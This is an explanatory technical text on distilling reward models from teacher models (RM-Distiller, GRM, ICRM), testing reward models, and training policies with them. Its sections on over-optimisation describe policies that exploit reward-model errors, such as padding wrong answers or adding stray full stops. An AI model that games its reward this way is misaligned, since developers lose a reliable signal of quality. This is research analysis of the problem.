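RM-Distiller's weight of 0.2 and Yang and colleagues' 0.01 apply to losses on different scales, because Yang and colleagues sum the log-likelihood over the answer and RM-Distiller averages it. For a 200-token answer with a loss of 1 per token, each log-likelihood term contributes about 0.2 to the total. The scoring losses differ far more. A Bradley-Terry loss starts at 0.69, while squared error on a score gap of 6 starts at 36, or 21.6 after weighting. The text terms are therefore smallest relative to the scoring loss at the start of training, when a random scoring layer should do the most damage. Their share of the loss grows as the student's gaps approach the teacher's.

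### What a closed teacher leaves out

The KL term needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues can't get these probabilities from GPT-4o, so they set $\beta$ to zero and keep only the log-likelihood term, leaving a weight of 0.8 for the scoring loss. In the example, the penalty drops to 0.139.

Matching the student's token probabilities to the teacher's requires an open teacher and a student that divides text into the same tokens. If one model treats "rightmost" as a single token and the other splits it into "right" and "most", their probabilities can't be matched token by token. Qwen3-14B and the Qwen2.5 student avoid this problem because they come from the same family. A developer who pairs models from different families has the same limitation as one with a closed teacher.

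Training also takes more compute, since the student processes a third text alongside each pair. The developer can discard the output layer once training ends, so scoring takes no extra compute.

### An uneven ablation

Adding generative regularisation, the last step in RM-Distiller's ablation, raised the RewardBench average by 2.7 points with GPT-4o as teacher and by 1.5 with Qwen3-14B. The table shows the weights Zhou and colleagues tried.

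| Teacher | Log-likelihood weight | KL weight | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0 | 78.2 | 60.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0 | 79.5 | 61.1 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 0 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 78.2 | 62.2 | 30.4 |
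| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80.2 | 62.7 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 79.0 | 61.6 | 31.5 |

With Qwen3-14B, the log-likelihood term alone raised the RewardBench score by 0.2 points and lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.1. The whole RewardBench gain therefore depends on the KL term, and on one value of its weight. If a weight of 0.2 were a real optimum, the score at 0.1 should fall between the scores at 0 and 0.2, but it was lower than both. The four regularised students average 79.1, only 0.4 above the student without regularisation. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives a gain of 1.1 instead of 2.7. These averages may understate the effect, since they include weights that could be too large, but the reported gains overstate it, because each is the best of several attempts.

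The RM-Bench averages show a clearer pattern, rising to a peak at a KL weight of 0.2 and then falling in both series. All three KL weights score at least 1.2 points higher than the log-likelihood term alone. This is the best evidence that the KL term helps, but it relies on a single run without the term, which may have scored low by chance.

Other groups' results suggest how large such accidents can be. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained GRM for *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, using the same base model and number of pairs as Yang and colleagues. Their retrained model scored 73.0 on RewardBench, compared with the published 69.5, and 80.8 on Safety, compared with 65.4. Some of that difference must come from training settings, but it is larger than either gain in RM-Distiller's ablation.

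The table cannot show that 0.2 is the right weight, or that regularisation helps at all with Qwen3-14B, but it does make a modest benefit with GPT-4o plausible. Five runs at each of four weights would resolve most of this uncertainty and take about 60 GPU hours at the speed Zhou and colleagues report.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, regularisation also seems to have undone part of what the refined pairs achieved. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 79.8 to 86.4 on Easy but fell from 34.6 to 32.2 on Hard. By the earlier calculation, style's contribution to the reward gap grew from 0.62 to 0.78 standard deviations, and quality's from 0.22 to 0.32. The student got better at judging answers in matching styles but relied more on style when the styles differed. The log-likelihood term also moved Qwen3-14B's student toward style, and adding the KL term at 0.2 more than reversed this. The shift toward style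 may occur because learning to predict a teacher's polished answers makes polish easier for the scoring layer to detect, but nobody has tested this.

### Whether the text has to come from the teacher

If the purpose is to preserve what the student already knew, a frozen copy of the student would be a more natural reference than the teacher's text, and it would always share the student's vocabulary. The teacher's text might also help by showing the student what a good answer looks like. RM-Distiller's ablation can't separate these two effects, because every regularised student learned from the teacher's answers.

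In a related test, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in the text loss with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text from websites, papers and books. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well. With 40,000, it raised HHH-Alignment from 70.3 to 74.5, about half the gain from preferred answers, and nearly matched their gain on MT-Bench. Text unrelated to the preference data therefore supplied much of the benefit, which supports the idea of preservation. The rest may come from text that resembles the answers the student has to judge.

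The explanation also implies that regularisation should matter most when training data is scarce. Zhou and colleagues trained the full RM-Distiller method on only 1,000 prompts, and it still scored above 76 on RewardBench with both teachers. However, they did not repeat the ablation at that size.

### Two other losses with similar names

Keeping the reward model close to the teacher's own text, training on soft labels, and penalizing the policy during reinforcement learning all pull one distribution toward another, and papers describe all three with the same words.

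| Method | What it compares | Which model it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Generative regularisation | Teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token | Reward model |
| Soft labels | Teacher's and student's probabilities that one answer beats the other | Reward model |
| KL penalty on the policy | Next-token probabilities of the policy and its frozen starting copy | Policy |

Soft labels change what the student learns about a pair and need only one number per comparison. The generative regularisation term does not involve the pair, so reversing the teacher's preference would not change its value.

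The KL penalty on the policy averages over the policy's own text, whereas generative regularisation averages over a teacher's. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the two directions give different values. With the probabilities from the Python example, the divergence is 0.092 in the policy penalty's direction and 0.085 in the other. Zhou and colleagues switched off the KL loss on the policy in their reinforcement learning runs, and Yang and colleagues set theirs to zero, but both groups still regularised the reward model.

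### Smoothing rewards within an answer

Token probabilities can also guide the rewards themselves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the RM-Distiller team, use them in their ICRM method, which uses the reward after every token as well as at the end.

Treat the reward of an unfinished answer as the chance, between 0 and 1, that it will turn out well. If the next token has probability $P$, then

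$$r(\text{before}) = P\,r(\text{after}) + (1-P)\,\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the other tokens that could have come next. The reward before and after the token can therefore differ by at most $1-P$. After "You can use L[-1", a closing bracket is almost certain, so writing it should hardly change the reward. After "You can use L[", the next token decides whether the answer is right, and if it had a probability of only 0.3, the reward could move by as much as 0.7.

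The method imposes this limit indirectly. It gives every partial answer the label of the full one, 1 for preferred and 0 for rejected, and trains the student to predict that label from each. For two neighbouring partial answers, the loss on one is multiplied by the probability of the token between them and by the student's current confidence in the label for the other. If the token has probability 0.9 and the student is 80% confident, the weight is 0.72. A frozen model called the generator supplies the token probabilities. It can be the model that wrote the answers or, when the answers come from many sources, a model fine-tuned on them. In one test, the added loss lengthened each training step from 4.6 to 5.4 seconds.

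Zhou, Wang and colleagues built ICRM on top of GRM, so it also includes the text-prediction loss. With a two-billion-parameter student, ICRM raised the RewardBench average from 73.0 to 75.8 with 40,000 pairs and from 73.2 to 75.7 with 400,000. With 10,000 pairs, the gain was only 0.2 points. Their comparison with older methods at 400,000 pairs mistakenly uses scores from Yang and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter students trained on 40,000 pairs. The correct scores for margins, label smoothing and ensembles are between 70.2 and 71.0, still well below ICRM's.

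The generator's probabilities contributed little to this result. Removing them lowered the score of the student trained on 40,000 pairs from 75.8 to 75.2, while removing the weights based on the neighbour's confidence lowered it to 73.5. A developer could probably drop the generator and keep most of the gain.

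## Testing the reward model before it is used

A reward model can rank its training pairs almost perfectly and still fail on the text generated during reinforcement learning, so developers test it first. Testing takes much less time than reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on an eight-billion-parameter reward model, while each of their reinforcement learning runs took two days on 16 GPUs.

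The table gives a sensible order for the checks. The later ones can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Check | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Accuracy on prompts that were not in training | Close to 50%, or far below accuracy on the training pairs |
| Style against quality | Accuracy when the worse answer is longer or more formatted | Below 50%, though accuracy with matched styles is above it |
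| Known biases | Accuracy on pairs that each target one bias | Far below the teacher's accuracy on the same pairs |
| Human labels | Agreement with people on new pairs | High agreement with the teacher but low agreement with people |
| Size of preferences | Reward gaps against the teacher's score gaps | Gaps as wide for near ties as for blunders |

For the first check, the developer should hold out whole prompts. In RM-Distiller, a refined pair and the original pair share a prompt and a rejected answer, so holding out random pairs would test the student on answers it has already seen. The developer should also hold out all the answers written by one of the models, because a student that has learned to recognise the other models' styles will do noticeably worse on them.

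### RM-Distiller against binary labels

The table compares the full RM-Distiller method with the plain Bradley-Terry student. In the labelled scenario, the plain student had no teacher, so both rows show the same baseline.

| Scenario | Teacher | RewardBench, plain | RewardBench, full | RM-Bench Hard, plain | RM-Bench Hard, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | GPT-4o | 70.3 | 79.5 | 13.6 | 32.2 |
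| Unlabelled | Qwen3-14B | 71.8 | 80.2 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| Labelled | GPT-4o | 73.8 | 83.6 | 43.2 | 42.0 |
| Labelled | Qwen3-14B | 73.8 | 84.5 | 43.2 | 40.5 |
| Unlabelled, 1,000 prompts | GPT-4o | 50.3 | 76.1 | 10.3 | 31.4 |
| Unlabelled, 1,000 prompts | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 76.4 | 15.2 | 31.9 |

With the full training set, Zhou and colleagues gained between 8 and 11 points on RewardBench. In the unlabelled scenario, Chat Hard and Safety improved most, though with GPT-4o as teacher, Chat Hard rose only from 37.7 to 51.1, about what guessing would give. In the labelled scenario, Reasoning rose by 27 points with GPT-4o and 31 with Qwen3-14B. Chat Hard fell by 7.0 and 1.6 points respectively, which a developer would miss by looking only at the average.

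The full method did better with 1,000 prompts than the plain student did with 10,000, which looks like the strongest evidence for richer signals. But the plain student may have trained too little on the smaller set. Zhou and colleagues list a batch size of 16 and a single pass through the data. If they kept those settings, the plain student made only about 63 updates on 1,000 prompts, compared with 625 on the full set. The full method can make up to twice as many updates from the same prompts because it adds refined pairs, and it also trains on the teacher's text. Training the plain student on its 1,000 pairs for several passes would show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

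Both teachers are well behind current models, so these gains may not carry over to a newer teacher.

### When style opposes quality

In the unlabelled scenario, the full method more than doubled the Hard score with GPT-4o and nearly doubled it with Qwen3-14B. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the students still preferred it about two times in three. Using ten times as many prompts raised the full method's Hard score by only 0.8 points with GPT-4o and 2.7 with Qwen3-14B, so more data of the same kind is unlikely to fix this preference.

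In the labelled scenario, the Easy and Normal scores improved but the Hard score did not. The earlier split of the average reward gap into quality and style may explain why. The table gives both contributions in standard deviations and, for comparison, the teachers' own scores as judges.

| Scorer | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain student, labelled pairs | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Full method, GPT-4o as teacher | 0.46 | 0.66 |
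| Full method, Qwen3-14B as teacher | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 0.52 | 0.46 |

By this estimate, the students judge quality about as well as their teachers but rely more on style, and the two changes roughly cancel out on Hard. Dropping the pairs on which teacher and label disagree is probably not the cause, because students trained with the margin loss used data filtered the same way and scored 48.2 and 49.1 on Hard.

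A developer can run a similar test on any task with checkable answers by asking a language model to lengthen wrong answers and add headings and lists. If the student scores these above short correct answers more than half the time, a policy can raise its reward by padding wrong answers instead of correcting them.

### What the student inherits from the teacher

EvalBiasBench covers six biases, including length. The worse answer in each example has a feature that makes it misleadingly appealing. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the teacher.

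| Bias | What the worse answer does | GPT-4o | Plain student | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Goes on longer | 44.1 | 5.9 | 17.7 |
| Concreteness | Adds specific-sounding details | 100.0 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
| Empty reference | Invents a text missing from the prompt | 65.4 | 7.7 | 69.2 |
| Content continuation | Continues the user's text instead of doing the task | 95.8 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
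| Nested instruction | Follows a command inside the user's text | 41.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Familiar knowledge | Repeats something well known that doesn't fit | 79.2 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Overall | | 70.0 | 30.0 | 57.5 |

The percentages are all consistent with a test of 80 pairs, 17 of them about length, in which the teachers judged each pair in both orders. If so, the overall gain is 22 pairs, which is too large to be noise. Single rows are much less reliable. On length, the student improved from one correct pair to three out of 17, which is still far worse than guessing. With Qwen3-14B as teacher, the overall score rose from 47.5% to 63.8%, compared with the teacher's 75.0%.

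The plain student did not get all of these biases from GPT-4o. GPT-4o made no mistakes on concreteness, but its students got about half of those pairs wrong. The student's base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored 44.4 overall when Zhou and colleagues used it as a judge without further training, so training on GPT-4o's binary labels left it more biased than before. The additional bias probably came from the answer pairs, as with length.

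On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow the constraints in a prompt, the full method's student outscored GPT-4o by 57.9% to 50.8%. The student taught by Qwen3-14B scored 57.7%, compared with its teacher's 54.2%. GPT-4o's score is easy to beat, because 50.8% would be close to guessing on a test with two answers per prompt. The plain student scored 50.2%.

A student can still do better than its teacher's quick scores, because it also learns from the more careful comparisons and repairs the teacher makes during refinement.

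### A specialised student in Arabic

Zhou and colleagues also trained students on 10,000 prompts from an Arabic preference dataset, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They tested the students on 1,000 GPT-5-filtered pairs from the same dataset. The plain student scored 72.2 and the student trained with the full method scored 85.4. The comparison is fair because both students started from the same prompts, and the gain is many times the sampling error.

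They also compared their student with five general reward models of about eight billion parameters, which scored between 75.9 and 83.2. They conclude that general reward models perform poorly in specialised domains and that their method adapts quickly to such domains. But their student had trained on prompts from the same dataset as the test, and they did not train the general models on that dataset. Familiar prompts could account for much of the student's lead, which is only 2.2 points over the best two models and little more than the sampling error. The comparison would be fairer if they had also trained the general models on the 10,000 Arabic prompts. The plain student scored below all five general models, so training on familiar prompts with binary labels was not enough to beat them.

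### Agreement with people, and relatives of the teacher

Human labels can separate the teacher's mistakes from the student's. Suppose people label 500 new pairs, and the teacher agrees with them on 400. If the student is right on 340 of those 400, it has failed to learn 60 judgements that the teacher gets right, and better pairs or a better loss might help. If it is wrong on 80 of the other 100, it has probably copied the teacher's errors, and the developer needs a different teacher or some human labels in training. The student's overall accuracy of 72% wouldn't show which problem matters more.

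Replacing the people with another language model is risky if that model is related to the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in language models used as judges. Preference leakage occurs when a judge inflates a student's scores because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same model family.

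GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and copies of two smaller models were fine-tuned on each set of answers. The large models then judged these students against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. If both judges favor their own students equally, this means that GPT-4o prefers its own student in 62% of comparisons and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 38%.

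The effect varied widely. GPT-4o and Llama had scores of −0.1% and 1.7% with the two student models, and all the large scores involved Gemini. Within each of three model families, the smallest student had the highest score. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn recurring surface features of the data, such as format.

These students generated text, but tests of reward models can have a similar flaw. If GPT-4o labels the training pairs and a related model labels the test pairs, a student that copies GPT-4o's preferences will score well even if people don't share them. RM-Bench partly avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote most of both the better and the worse answers, so a preference for its style doesn't by itself favour the better answer.

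The student's base model can also add bias. Malik and colleagues scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a related model, slightly higher than other reward models did. Test pairs should therefore include answers from many models, with each model's answer better in some pairs and worse in others.

### Whether the reward gaps have the right size

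To test the size of the reward gaps, a developer can group held-out pairs by the teacher's score gap and average the student's reward gap in each group. The averages should rise steadily from near ties to blunders. In the Python example, a student with a reward gap of 3.1 for the blunder and 2.9 for the near tie has ranked both pairs correctly but learned almost nothing about how strong each preference is. The rank correlation between the teacher's gaps and the student's gaps summarises the result in one number that does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Zhou and colleagues do not report this test for RM-Distiller, although their loss trains the student to match the score gaps.

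High agreement with the teacher shows only that the student reproduces its grades, which may be wrong. Asking people which of two preferences is stronger would provide an independent check.

RewardBench 2 tests the size of reward gaps without using a teacher. Its Ties section has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the student gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "black" 3.9, the order is right, but "red" leads "green" by 0.8 while "green" leads "black" by only 0.3. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than "green" to "black", even though only "black" is wrong.

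The other five sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Each of their prompts has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time would rank it above all three only 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The comparisons share the right answer, so they are not independent, and the real figure should be higher. Even so, some of the roughly 20-point drop from the original RewardBench must come from the format rather than from harder questions.

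### How well accuracy predicts a better policy

Developers want a reward model that produces a better policy, and benchmark accuracy is only a proxy for that. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that developers had begun tuning their models to the benchmark.

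Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model separately. One was best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

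They also trained 17 policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the policies started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
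| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Malik and colleagues found that a very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but above about 50, accuracy was almost no help in predicting how good the policy would be. In the first group, the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.6. The three most accurate reward models barely improved the policy. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different post-training. These three also scored higher on RM-Bench (70.1 to 71.2) than the reward models that worked well (at most 69.1). Liu and colleagues had found a high correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, but that correlation may not hold when the reward model and policy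 have different origins.

The experiment included only three reward models from a single base, and it doesn't show why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of using the finished reward model. For a developer with a teacher, this means choosing a student from the policy's family where possible.

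### Why the spread of rewards matters

Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer gets the highest reward, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this through reward variance, the variance of the rewards that the policy's own answers to a prompt receive:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

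where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy. In the simplest case, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities $\pi(y)$. Ignoring any penalty for leaving the starting model, the gradient for an answer's score is $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. If the policy writes two answers equally often and they earn 7 and 3, the gradients are 1 and −1. If they earn 4.52 and 4.50, the gradients are 0.005 and −0.005. The ranking is the same, but the policy hardly changes.

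Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. In the example, the variance falls from 4 to 0.0001, so this minimum time is about 34 times longer. For the simple case above, they also prove that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate model gives a very high reward to some good answer.

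In their experiments, they used a large existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B. They made a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the six.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
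|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, compressed rewards | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and 0.94 for a combination of the two. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate but have low variance. Razin and colleagues also note that accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the gains from an imperfect reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

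A developer can measure the reward variance before training by having the starting policy write several answers to each prompt and scoring them. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so the developer must first put the candidate reward models on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's rewards by their standard deviation over a fixed set of answers. Checking accuracy on the policy's own answers is also worthwhile, because the students that were highly accurate only on other models' text trained poor policies.

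Low reward variance on a prompt is correct if all of the policy's answers are about equally good. It is a fault when the teacher or a human rater sees clear differences between the answers but the student's rewards are nearly the same. In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out that for two equally likely answers the variance is a quarter of the squared reward gap, and they add a loss that widens the gaps. They report better policies, but they used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. Such a loss would conflict with a teacher's grades, because it would also widen the gaps between answers the teacher rated nearly equal.

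## Training a language model with the reward model

Once a reward model has passed its tests, the developer can use it to train the policy. The algorithm raises the average reward while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model. Lee and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big),$$

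where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is its frozen starting copy and $\beta$, which they set to 0.05, is the weight on staying close to that copy.

### How one number changes a whole answer

The reward model scores only finished answers, so training has to adjust every token using a single score. Lee and colleagues use REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this. A second network, the value model, predicts the final reward from the text so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value model predicts 5 and the answer receives 7, the advantage is 2, and training makes every token in the answer more likely. A reward of 3 would instead make every token less likely, including those in correct parts of the answer.

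Zhou and colleagues tested RM-Distiller's rewards with three other algorithms. PPO also uses a value model, and it limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, eight in these experiments, and compares each reward with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

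DAPO is a variant of GRPO. Among other changes, it draws extra prompts and discards those whose answers all earn the same reward.

The algorithms differ in how much they respond to the scale of the rewards. Under REINFORCE, doubling every reward doubles the advantages and halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. Under GRPO, doubling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation they are divided by also doubles. The relative spacing of rewards within a group still matters. Suppose four answers to the Python question are `L[-1]`, the clumsier but correct `L[len(L)-1]`, and two wrong ones. A student that has learned the teacher's grades might give them 9, 8, 2 and 2, which makes the clumsy answer's advantage 0.84. A student that exaggerates the gap between the correct answers might give 9, 5.5, 2 and 2, which lowers that advantage to 0.30. Both students rank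 the answers correctly, but the first student's rewards reinforce the clumsy answer much more strongly.

However, GRPO discards differences between prompts in how much their rewards vary. Rewards of 9, 9, 8 and 8 produce advantages of 1 and −1, as do rewards of 9, 9, 2 and 2. Even if a student has learned that the answers to the first prompt are nearly tied, GRPO updates the policy as strongly on that prompt as on the second. If the answers are in fact equally good, GRPO scales the student's errors up to the size of real differences in quality. Low reward variance slows training when the algorithm uses raw rewards. It is less of an obstacle under GRPO, but the faster training may be fitting noise. PPO implementations usually rescale advantages over the whole batch, which preserves the differences between prompts.

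### Reward up, quality down

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward after the answers have stopped improving. It happens because the policy exploits an error in the reward model.

Suppose the starting policy answers the Python question correctly 60% of the time, gives a plain wrong answer 39% of the time and a long, confident wrong answer 1% of the time. The reward model overvalues length, so it scores these answers 2, 0 and 4. With a KL penalty of strength $b$, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is found by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/b}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from the starting policy, much as longer training does.

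| Penalty strength $b$ | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1.24 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 78% |
| 1 | 2.06 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2.93 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 3.96 | 2% |

At first, the reward rises mostly because the policy replaces plain wrong answers with correct ones. Later, it keeps rising because the policy replaces correct answers with long wrong ones, so the change can't be detected from the reward alone. A test set drawn from the starting policy's answers would hardly reveal the problem either, since only one in a hundred of those answers is long and wrong. The table also shows why the scale of the rewards matters when there is a KL penalty, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $b$.

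To find the turning point, a developer has to measure quality at several points during training, using a measure the policy isn't training on, such as human ratings, known answers or a judge unrelated to the teacher. Lee and colleagues did something similar to choose a checkpoint. They picked four with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

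Even so, the summaries from their trained policies often ended in stray full stops and spaces, which they suspected came from reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors). They used a program to remove these symbols before showing the summaries to human raters, which kept the raters' attention on the content but also hid one of the faults that training had introduced.

### What RM-Distiller's rewards did for a policy

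Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, to get a starting policy. They then trained it with rewards from either the plain Bradley-Terry student or the full RM-Distiller student, both of which had GPT-4o as their teacher. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, or from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users.

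The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with fixed answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long. The starting policy scored 8.9, and its answers averaged 1,017 characters.

| Prompts | Algorithm | Win rate, binary labels | Win rate, full method | Length, binary labels | Length, full method |
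|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 14.3 | 16.9 | 2,045 | 1,927 |
| HH-RLHF | GRPO | 17.9 | 20.1 | 2,310 | 2,342 |
| HH-RLHF | DAPO | 18.3 | 20.5 | 2,005 | 2,487 |
| ShareGPT | PPO | 13.8 | 16.2 | 2,584 | 2,293 |
| ShareGPT | GRPO | 17.9 | 19.9 | 2,360 | 2,090 |
| ShareGPT | DAPO | 17.5 | 20.2 | 2,200 | 2,335 |

The full method won all six comparisons by 1.9 to 2.7 points. It also won on every measure of two benchmarks that test whether answers follow detailed constraints. On the stricter of the two FollowBench measures, for example, the score with HH-RLHF prompts and PPO rose from 46.9 to 48.4.

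These gains are small compared with the others in the table. The binary student already accounted for between two thirds and about four fifths of the improvement over the starting policy. Switching from PPO to GRPO while keeping the binary student added 3.6 points with one set of prompts and 4.1 with the other, more than the better reward model added in any setting. A developer still using PPO might gain more by changing the algorithm before the reward model.

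Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 18% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, and no single comparison is convincing. Winning all six comparisons is better evidence, but they appear to use the same two reward models, so a lucky training run for one of them would affect all six results. The gains on FollowBench's stricter measure are also oddly uniform. They are between 1.5 and 1.6 points in all six comparisons, and separately trained policies usually vary more than that.

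A more serious problem is that GPT-4o was the judge as well as the teacher. Both students learned from its preferences, but the full method copied them in more detail and also trained on text GPT-4o wrote. If GPT-4o has preferences that people don't share, a policy trained with the full method would be more likely to match them, and this preference leakage would look the same as better answers. Zhou and colleagues argue that the length-controlled results reflect real quality rather than verbosity. But adjusting for length corrects for only one such preference, and every trained policy wrote answers about twice as long as the starting policy's.

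Their one test with human raters avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent for online shopping, using DAPO and the same two reward models. Five experts rated answers to 1,000 internal test questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 3.1, the policy trained with the binary student 3.4, and the policy trained with the full method 3.5. Adding rewards for following fixed rules raised the average to 3.6.

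The full method won by a tenth of a point, which Zhou and colleagues call a large margin. Because they rounded the averages to one decimal place, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.2. The binary student had already gained 0.3 points, and a few hand-written rules then added as much as the full method had.

These experiments support the claim that the full method makes a somewhat better reward model for training a policy than binary labels do. They don't show which part of the method helped, because no policy was trained with a reward model that used score gaps alone, refined pairs alone, or any of the rival distillation methods that Zhou and colleagues compared on RewardBench. The two students also differ in the number of training pairs, so the extra data could account for some of the gain.

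The experiments also provide little evidence about over-optimisation. Zhou and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and trained for ten passes through the prompts, which gave the policy plenty of opportunity to exploit its reward model. They report smoother gradients and less fluctuation with the full method and take this as a sign of more reliable supervision. But training can also be smooth while a policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Plotting the reward alongside the win rate over the course of training would be a better test.

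### Human ratings of policies trained on AI feedback

Lee and colleagues (2023) provide much stronger evidence from human raters, though on a different question. They compared policies trained with AI labels (RLAIF) to policies trained with human labels (RLHF). The AI labels came from the largest PaLM 2 model, while the reward models and policies used the smallest. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

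| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels preferred to starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmlessness, the raters judged each answer separately. They considered 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting policy. Adjusting for length slightly widened these differences.

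On summaries, adjusting for length removed more than half of the amount by which the trained policies' win rate against the starting policy exceeded 50%. The trained policies' summaries averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting policy, and people tended to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The adjustment barely changed the comparison between the policies trained on AI and human labels, since both had lengthened their summaries by about the same amount.

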